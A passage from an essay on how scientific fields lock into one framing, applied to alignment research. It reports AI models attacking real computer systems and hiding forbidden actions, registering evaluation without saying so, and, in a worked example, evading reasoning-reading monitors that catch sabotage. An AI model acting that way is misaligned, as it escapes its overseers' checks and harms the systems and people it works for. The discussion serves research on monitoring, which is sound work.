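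Sparse contact therefore helps only when a field is small, its samples are small and the rival methods are hard to tell apart. Those conditions sound like a young science, but Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities the model fits. They also think there are better remedies than limiting contact. Some researchers can keep testing both methods, or the whole field can require more data before it drops one. Either makes more sense than withholding results from people who already have little evidence.

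Real scientists argue with each other, which the researchers in Zollman's model cannot do. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) represents a theory as a set of linked hypotheses. A researcher who meets an objection to one of them looks for a reply before considering another theory. In this model, sharing more information usually helped and at worst did no harm, because an objection started a search for a reply instead of ending work on the theory. But the test of success was easier than Zollman's, since a run counted as successful if no theory ended with more supporters than the best one, even if many researchers still worked on the others.

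Pressure to conform can keep a group from adopting a better method. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) simulated groups of ten researchers who preferred to do what their colleagues did. The new method worked 55 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. When the preference was negligible, groups settled on the new method in 96 per cent of runs. When it was stronger, they did so in 55 per cent, only slightly more often than chance. At that strength, having one more colleague using the old method than the new one affected a researcher's choice four times as much as the new method's real advantage did.

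Some of these researchers used the worse method while privately believing the other was better. To an outsider, their agreement would look the same as sincere agreement.

The shape of the network mattered more under this pressure. Rings still did fairly well. But when two close-knit groups had a single link between them, and the pressure was strong enough, they settled on different methods in a quarter to a half of runs. The person with the outside contact learned which method was better but kept using the group's method, so the others never saw the better one tried. A residential community whose members have few ties elsewhere resembles one of these groups more than a ring.

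Distrust does similar damage. In a related model, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor simulated researchers who could see all the evidence but discounted any that came from people who disagreed with them. The researchers split into factions and generally ended up with less accurate beliefs. Separate groups are useful to each other only if they eventually see and believe each other's results.

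Clear historical examples of Zollman's effect are hard to find. The usual one is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain unsuited to showing them. By the standard account, this widely read study persuaded doctors to drop the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the main bacterium responsible in the 1980s.

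Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that hardly anyone was working on the bacterial theory by then. One search for papers on ulcers and bacteria returned only ten, most of them about other topics, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. They doubt that there is a better example of a negative result stopping active research, because a surprising negative result usually starts a controversy. Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables in quantum mechanics comes fairly close, although de Broglie had given up his version of the idea before the proof appeared.

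### The illusion of understanding

The researchers in Zollman's model can recognise a success, but in a pre-paradigmatic field a theory may look good only because nobody has checked where it fails. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, April 2026) reports a simulation of this harder situation.

Louis and Dubova's artificial world has between three and eight variables. Some regions contain real patterns and the rest are noise. Between 20 and 200 simulated scientists carry out 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. Each scientist's theory is a very small neural network that predicts the results. The scientists exchange data and copy pieces of one another's theories. A setting called success bias controls how strongly they prefer to copy from theories that seem to be doing well. Louis and Dubova ran the simulation 2,301 times with randomly chosen settings.

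They scored every theory in two ways. Perceived success measured how well the theory fitted the data the scientists had collected, which is all a real scientist could check. Actual success measured how well it predicted new data from the part of the world it was supposed to cover. They call the gap between the two scores an illusion of understanding.

The gap between perceived and actual success appeared even when nobody copied anybody, so social learning did not create it. It grew sharply as the world became more complex, because actual success fell while perceived success stayed about the same. It was also wider for larger neural networks, which can memorise more noise.

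Success bias widened the gap further, but it hardly changed the quality of the average theory (its correlation with average actual success was only −0.05). With more success bias, though, a community's worst theories improved (a correlation of 0.36) and its best ones got worse (−0.57). Scientists with poor theories gained by copying better ones. But people studying the same region also came to make much the same predictions, so fewer of them could find something better than the current favourite.

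The problem persisted even in communities with good judgement, where the most influential scientists had the better theories. When success bias was strong in these communities, the best theories had a median error score of 87.5, compared with 67.7 in communities without success bias.

Louis and Dubova next had a program search for the settings that made the scientists' theories look most successful. The program chose strong success bias and the largest neural networks allowed. Communities with these settings ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success, compared with communities whose settings were random.

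Success bias is useful where the main danger is a very bad theory, but harmful where one excellent theory would be enough because everyone else could then adopt it. Louis and Dubova think science is mostly like the second case. Their argument is weaker if scientists cannot tell how good their theories are, because a community might then produce an excellent one and fail to notice.

The simulation also leaves out a lot. Each scientist holds one theory at a time, nobody argues, and everyone in a community copies by the same rule. Louis and Dubova point out that influence in the communities the program designed was about as unequal as citations are in five real sciences. This is weak support for the simulation, because citations are unequal for many other reasons, such as older papers having had more time to collect them.

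### Fields that lose an eminent scientist

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests a version of this claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had recently published with 31,142 similar subfields associated with eminent scientists who had not died.

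After a scientist died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. This rise grew over time, and within five years it offset the collaborators' decline.

The additional papers were unusually good, as measured by citations. People who had never worked with the dead scientist published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the most-cited one per cent, but no more that ranked in the least-cited quarter. Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on more recent research from elsewhere and were less likely to build on the dead scientist's papers.

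In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 eminent scientists sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, and only three others edited journals. Few could therefore have used such positions to keep outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent person. More outsiders arrived when the scientist had been especially highly cited, which supports this explanation. Fewer arrived when the subfield had settled on a narrow set of ideas, when its members worked closely together, or when the dead scientist's collaborators had influence over grants and journals. These last comparisons are only correlations, and some outsiders may have come because the death left topics and grant money free.

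Azoulay and colleagues' study of star scientists' deaths is better evidence than any simulation that established figures can slow a field down, because the timing of a death has little to do with the state of the research. About four in ten of the deaths were sudden. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". But the newcomers did not overturn what the field believed. The study covered mature subfields within a settled paradigm, so it offers little evidence about how a field chooses its first paradigm.

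A field's size may also slow it down, even without a dominant individual. In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans published a study of citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on work that is already famous, and new papers are less likely to become famous. They attribute this to readers who cannot keep up and fall back on work everyone knows. This is weaker evidence of a closed field than the study of deaths, since people can cite a famous paper out of habit while doing something different.

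### Four routes to lock-in

A field can hold on to a framing for several reasons, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Route | How it could work | Support from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Students choose successful supervisors and learn to see the problem as they do | Louis and Dubova argue for this but did not measure it |
| Hiring | Committees prefer work that already looks successful, so dissent can cost someone a job | Weatherall and O'Connor model pressure to conform, but have no data on jobs |
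| Funding | Established researchers review the grants, or donors back one approach | Azoulay and colleagues found almost no direct control by eminent scientists, but some signs of it among their collaborators |
| Shared measures | Everyone judges theories by the same imperfect score and copies the winners | Louis and Dubova show it in a simulation, and Chu and Evans's citation patterns are consistent with it |

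The historical cases fill some of the gaps. ARPA's backing of symbolic AI is stronger evidence for the funding route than anything in the table. For training, the best evidence is probably that physics students still learn the Copenhagen interpretation by default, though a poll cannot show how many would have chosen another interpretation without that training. Hiring has the weakest evidence of the four routes. Klaus Tausk's troubles in Trieste suggest that dissent can damage a career, but one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

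People can be reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist outside residential communities and intensive courses too. A student may defer to a famous supervisor, and so may a hiring committee or a grant panel.

Each route also needs a different remedy. A second funder can rescue an approach that the first has dropped, but if both judge applicants by the same misleading measure, they will tend to support the same people. Likewise, hiring more researchers will not bring in new ideas if they all trained in the same place. Lwoff, who corrected the phage group on lysogeny, was trained and paid outside the group.

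### The case for commitment

Kuhn thought that a science needs a lot of this stubbornness. When researchers take their foundations for granted, they can study a narrow range of problems in a depth that would otherwise make no sense. Nobody would have built an instrument as delicate as Coulomb's without a firm idea of what it should measure. Commitment also makes mistakes easier to see, because only people who know exactly what to expect can notice when something is slightly wrong. And if researchers abandoned a theory at the first bad result, they would never find out whether the theory was wrong or they had just misapplied it.

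Kuhn gives the example of the point in the Moon's orbit closest to the Earth, which moves slowly round the orbit. For about sixty years after Newton first calculated the rate of this movement, his theory gave only half the observed figure. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but most astronomers kept it, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. The astronomers who kept the law had behaved like the researcher in the worked example who was 90 per cent confident and went on testing after seven failures in ten.

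Nineteenth-century astronomers were just as patient with Mercury, whose orbit also shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Some looked for an unseen planet that might be pulling on it. This time the law was wrong, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference. For decades nobody could have known that Newton's law would fail for Mercury when it had held for the Moon.

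Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, point out that arrangements that preserve a diversity of approaches can also do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. If the ring of 100 that took 1,977 rounds had been doctors, many would have kept prescribing the worse treatment long after others had good evidence against it.

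But Kuhn's argument is a stronger case for individual researchers committing to a theory than for all of them committing to the same one. Nearly all Newtonian astronomers were stubborn about the same law. In Zollman's version, different people are stubborn about different theories, so someone is likely to be working on the right one, and each of them can still do the detailed work that Kuhn valued. Physicists in the 1950s could have worked this way, since having a few more people work on Bohm's theory would have taken very little effort away from other calculations.

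## Which features suit alignment research

Physicists in the 1950s could easily have spared a few people for Bohm's theory, because they already shared methods that worked. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field has such methods. Some think it has no paradigm, some think parts of it have had one for years, and others regard it as a branch of engineering that doesn't need one.

### Does alignment lack a paradigm?

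*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition by the agent-theory group Dovetail, says that alignment researchers agree on a cluster of problems but not on concepts, theories or methods. That would put them ahead of the Macy group, which by von Foerster's account did not share a single problem.

Interpretability has the best claim to a paradigm of any part of alignment research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that people often call it pre-paradigmatic too, but Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that its paradigm came from neuroscience. Researchers in both fields assume that networks represent things and can spread one representation over many neurons, and they find out what a part does by interfering with it.

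Sharkey divides the subject's history into two waves. From about 2012, researchers showed that neurons in image networks respond to recognisable things. They were then puzzled by "polysemantic" neurons, which seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the second wave, from about 2022, they explained polysemantic neurons through superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate these overlapping concepts into "features". By 2025 they still could not say exactly what a feature was, and larger autoencoders kept splitting features that smaller ones had treated as one. Sharkey thought the second wave had entered a crisis, in Kuhn's sense.

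A field needs a paradigm before it can have that kind of crisis. But Sharkey accepts that interpretability could count as pre-paradigmatic if it is treated as a branch of machine learning. A commenter asked what else to call a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that matter. The disagreement is partly about what "pre-paradigmatic" means. Many groups use the same interpretability methods, but nobody yet knows whether those methods will work on a superintelligence.

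Alignment as a whole may also have a dominant framing. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano argued that companies might build human-level AI without new insight into intelligence, so researchers should work out how to align systems of the existing kind. Morgan S (2026) writes in *Prosaic AI alignment* that this became roughly the default view in the field, although people forgot Christiano's reasons for it. Forgetting the arguments is a warning sign of lock-in, though Christiano's forecast about how AI would develop has held up well.

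Some safety engineers object to the whole discussion. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that alignment is only a system requirement, meaning a statement of what the users want. A self-driving car meets a requirement if it gets into the right lane for a turn. Safety needs a separate rule, such as not forcing other road users to brake or swerve sharply as the car crosses. A system can therefore do what its makers intend and still hurt people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that agents trained for alignment can still cause harm collectively, and recommends spending now on reducing harm and making institutions more resilient.

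This is a good argument against treating alignment as the whole of safety, but it does not remove the need for theory. Khlaaf wants developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, because general-purpose models have so many uses that nobody can assess all their risks. An engineer can list the road and weather conditions a car will face, but we need some theory of how a system behaves to list what it might do when it is more capable than its assessors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining the field by engineering methods would exclude work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power.

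The historical cases are therefore a better guide to some parts of alignment than to others. Interpretability and evaluations have methods that a course can teach, as phage research did in 1945. Work on superintelligence is closer to the Macy conferences, because researchers have no superintelligence to test their ideas on. For systems already in use, safety engineering is often a better guide than any of the five cases.

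### A shared set of models and tasks

The nearest equivalent to the phage treaty would be an agreement to test methods on the same few open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Some of this already happens informally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code for a tool that reads concepts from a model's middle layers, along with a demonstration on an open Qwen model. In an Anthropic exercise with a known answer, one team trained a model with a hidden defect and four other teams tried to find it.

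This example, with invented figures, shows what an agreement could achieve and what it could hide. Two laboratories want to catch models that sabotage their work. One reads the reasoning that a model writes down, and the other inspects the model's internal activity. While each uses its own model, nobody can tell whether their results differ because of the methods or the models, so they agree to test both methods on the same three open models and 1,000 staged cases of sabotage. The models write down their plans in 95 per cent of cases, and the first method spots 90 per cent of the written plans, so it catches 85.5 per cent of the sabotage (0.95 × 0.90). The second method catches 70 per cent, whether or not the model writes anything down. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so funders back the first method and the second laboratory loses its staff.

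A stronger model then appears that writes down its plans in only 30 per cent of cases, so the first method now catches 27 per cent. If the second method still catches 70 per cent, it is much better, but hardly anyone is working on it. The second method overtakes the first once the share of written plans falls below 0.70/0.90, or about 78 per cent. Further tests on the original three models, however careful, would never have shown this reversal.

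Models are already changing in this direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A stronger model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, a problem phage researchers did not have with viruses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally registered that it was being evaluated but did not say so.

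In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. If he is right, the models that everyone can study are the least likely to show the problem.

Laboratories could keep the benefits of agreement by choosing models of several sizes from one family and reporting the trend. If the share of written plans fell from 95 to 88 to 80 per cent as the models grew, the laboratories would know that the ranking was about to change. Companies could also run the shared tasks on their strongest unreleased models and publish only the scores.

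Interpretability researchers may already have been misled by a shared test object. Early work concentrated on InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports retraining the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. After retraining, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who took part in the original work and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, concludes that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that the difficulty came mostly from an ordinary fault in one design. Researchers had meanwhile spent years building tools to untangle networks.

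If Cammarata is right, the choice of InceptionV1 misled researchers much as the T phages misled Delbrück about lysogeny. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its evidence from language models is less complete. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90 per cent of its neurons' responses have one main job, but the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses are included. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the supporting research, including a comparison with random directions in the network. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to companies' unpublished architectures.

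### Courses, long stays and outsiders

Hands-on courses such as ARENA suit the parts of alignment that already have techniques. They can teach people in different places to run an experiment the same way, but they can also commit newcomers to a method that soon falls out of favour. Researchers still use the growth curve Delbrück taught in 1945, but sparse autoencoders went from a promising solution to the centre of a crisis in about three years.

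Courses are safer when they teach people to catch their own mistakes. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some were bound to give a positive result by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular interpretability methods similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

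Students could run every new tool on a random network as well as a trained one. If a tool gave convincing explanations for 60 of 100 neurons in the trained network and 45 of 100 in the random one, most of its apparent success would come from the tool rather than from what the network had learned. The habit of making this comparison would still be useful after the tool went out of date.

Long stays are more useful where nobody has a technique to teach, as in AFFINE's attempt to restate the central problem. Copenhagen is an encouraging precedent, but physicists there could check new theories against spectra. A month in a country house can produce new statements of the alignment problem without showing which is right, and participants may settle on whichever the most persuasive person prefers. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, close-knit groups with one outside link often kept a worse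 method because their members conformed. Alternating short stays with months at home, as phage researchers did, would expose new ideas to people who had not attended.

Outsiders bring knowledge the field lacks. Sharkey says neuroscientists had described neurons with mixed responses by about 1998, about twenty years before interpretability researchers treated them as a serious obstacle. He doubts that knowing this would have saved a huge amount of time. Neuroscientists also had an early version of superposition, so if Cammarata is right, borrowing from them helped entrench a mistaken framing.

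That is a reason to recruit from several fields. Researchers on AI ethics and on AI safety still work largely apart, though *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) tries to bridge the division. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give an example of what the two groups could share: a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Someone who has studied one problem should be able to help with the other, but an admissions system that rewards a close match with the mentors' projects would tend to turn that person away.

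### Rival centres, founders and funders

Competition between AI companies does not make their safety teams rival centres in the way the Pasteur Institute was. Each company builds advanced models and needs tools that work on them soon, so the teams may all neglect the same questions. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems, and Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Goodfire is a better example of a rival on this question, since its researchers argue that reverse-engineering is becoming easier. Universities could also be rivals if they had enough computing power and did not depend on the same donors.

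A dominant founder can get a field to agree on materials, as Delbrück did, but colleagues may then accept the founder's other judgements too readily. In *What just happened?*, a former OpenAI researcher argues that this happened with Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI. People came to treat the success of Christiano's forecasts as evidence for the company's strategy, even though he reportedly opposed part of it in private. He also framed the study of intelligence as an alternative to aligning existing kinds of system, when it might have helped researchers align them. The writer admits once voting down a post that criticised the community's silence about AI companies, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI. The account is openly partisan and relies partly on memory, but this admission is believable because it embarrasses the writer.

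A dominant funder can quickly give a young field posts and training, as Russell Sage did for behavioural economics. It can also unintentionally determine which framings survive. Coefficient Giving could end an approach without opposing it, because researchers it turns down have few other places to apply. Theoretical work that produces results slowly is most at risk. AFFINE believes the field's incentives are heavily tilted against such work, though it has a reason to say so because it is raising money for that work.

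### Less time and a changing subject

In 2021 Subedi and Barr could still study T phages that had been in storage for 48 years. Alignment researchers can also keep an old open-weight model unchanged, but the systems they worry about will be different within months. A finding about one model is therefore most useful if it comes with a prediction about the next model.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. The laser builders Collins studied withheld details from rivals, but anyone who got a laser working could study it freely. Outsiders cannot examine the internals of a company's strongest model, so they often have to trust the company's account of what happened inside it. Shared courses and long stays cannot fix this, although staff exchanges might help a little.

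The time available for alignment research depends on politics as well as technology. Alexander (2026) describes two broad plans in *Against SURA*. One is a global pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades. In the other, companies that take alignment seriously use up their lead over less careful rivals, perhaps two to six months, on alignment research with very advanced AI. A pause of decades would give researchers time for the slow, sparse contact that worked best in Zollman's simulations. If they had only months, they would have to choose among existing ideas, so they would need to develop any rival framings beforehand.

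AI systems now do much of the research that people can specify precisely. No historical community had to consider this. AFFINE's organisers conclude that people should concentrate on finding the right questions. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, partly agrees and suggests that theorists break alignment into mathematical problems for AI to solve, but adds that later models may be good at finding the questions too. AI has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Halberstadt expects that if humanity survives without a pause in AI development, it will be because someone asked a future model to solve alignment and it did a decent job. On this view, the urgent task is to make the next few generations of models trustworthy enough to be given that problem.

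The two sides differ over whether AI can judge a framing as well as it can solve a problem. The Riemann hypothesis has had a precise statement since 1859, and mathematicians can check a proof of it. Alignment has no agreed statement, and a model could give a convincing answer to the wrong question. This makes it more urgent for people to work out how they would recognise a good framing, but not to choose one. If AI cuts the time needed to explore a framing from a year to a month, researchers can explore ten in less time than one used to take, so they have less reason to drop nine of them early.

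### The interpretability team's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had largely moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was one of the most influential in the field and had done much to spread the earlier framing.

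Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Models were doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude and other systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why.

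The team also had a promising alternative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked them by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

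The change is good evidence that an established group can revise its framing, even after years of publications and training. Its leaders responded to difficulties in the research and to new behaviour in the models. The change did not require anyone to die or retire first, unlike the changes in the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied. The new direction also resembles the choice researchers made in several of the successful historical cases, to set aside a large question for a smaller one whose answers they could check.

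But a company's need for results within 18 months is also the kind of pressure AFFINE warns about. The team changed its goal without showing that full explanation is impossible. Cammarata had published the case for optimism only weeks earlier. If every group had left reverse-engineering at once, the field would have behaved like Zollman's fully connected researchers, who all abandon the better treatment after the same bad results. Goodfire's decision to continue makes that less likely. The episode is therefore evidence against lock-in at Anthropic, but the field still needs groups that do not follow Anthropic's lead.

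### Safeguards and how to test them

Donors could fund several programmes that start from different statements of the alignment problem. Each programme would register its predictions about the next generation of models before anyone has tested those models, and an outside panel would score the predictions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes making such registration an enforceable rule. Registration would have helped at the Macy conferences, where Gerard and McCulloch never agreed on what result would settle their argument.

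Donors should not drop a programme after one bad round. In the earlier example, the better treatment had about a one in eighteen chance of succeeding no more than three times in ten. The chance of two such results in a row was only about one in 330, so waiting for a second failure makes donors much less likely to drop a good approach, at modest cost. Repeated failed predictions would be a reason to doubt that a framing applies to superintelligence, though accurate ones would not prove that it does.

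Courses could teach two or three rival statements of the problem, each presented by someone who believes it. An organiser could test whether this helps by randomly assigning cohorts to learn either one statement or three. Everyone in a cohort would have to take the same version, because participants discuss the course with each other. A year later, all participants would write down the central problem and the best objection to their own view, and judges who did not know which version each person had taken would compare the answers. If the cohorts taught one statement agreed with one another much more but gave weaker objections, their course would be entrenching one framing.

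Programmes could also assign some places by lottery. A programme with 120 places might admit its 80 strongest applicants and draw the other 40 at random from the next 80. Suppose three years later 80 per cent of the lottery's winners work in alignment, compared with 60 per cent of the losers. With 40 people in each group, the gap of 20 points has a standard error of 10, so chance could still just about explain it. Combining three cohorts would cut the standard error to about 6, and a gap of the same size would then be convincing. The result would apply only to applicants near the cut-off, and the strongest might benefit more or less.

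The organisers would lose little by using a lottery, since they can barely tell these 80 applicants apart. The lottery would also admit some people whose experience does not match the mentors' projects. The organisers could then compare what the winners and losers work on. If the winners mostly continue their mentors' research, while losers who enter the field anyway choose more varied problems, the programme is bringing people into alignment but narrowing what they study.
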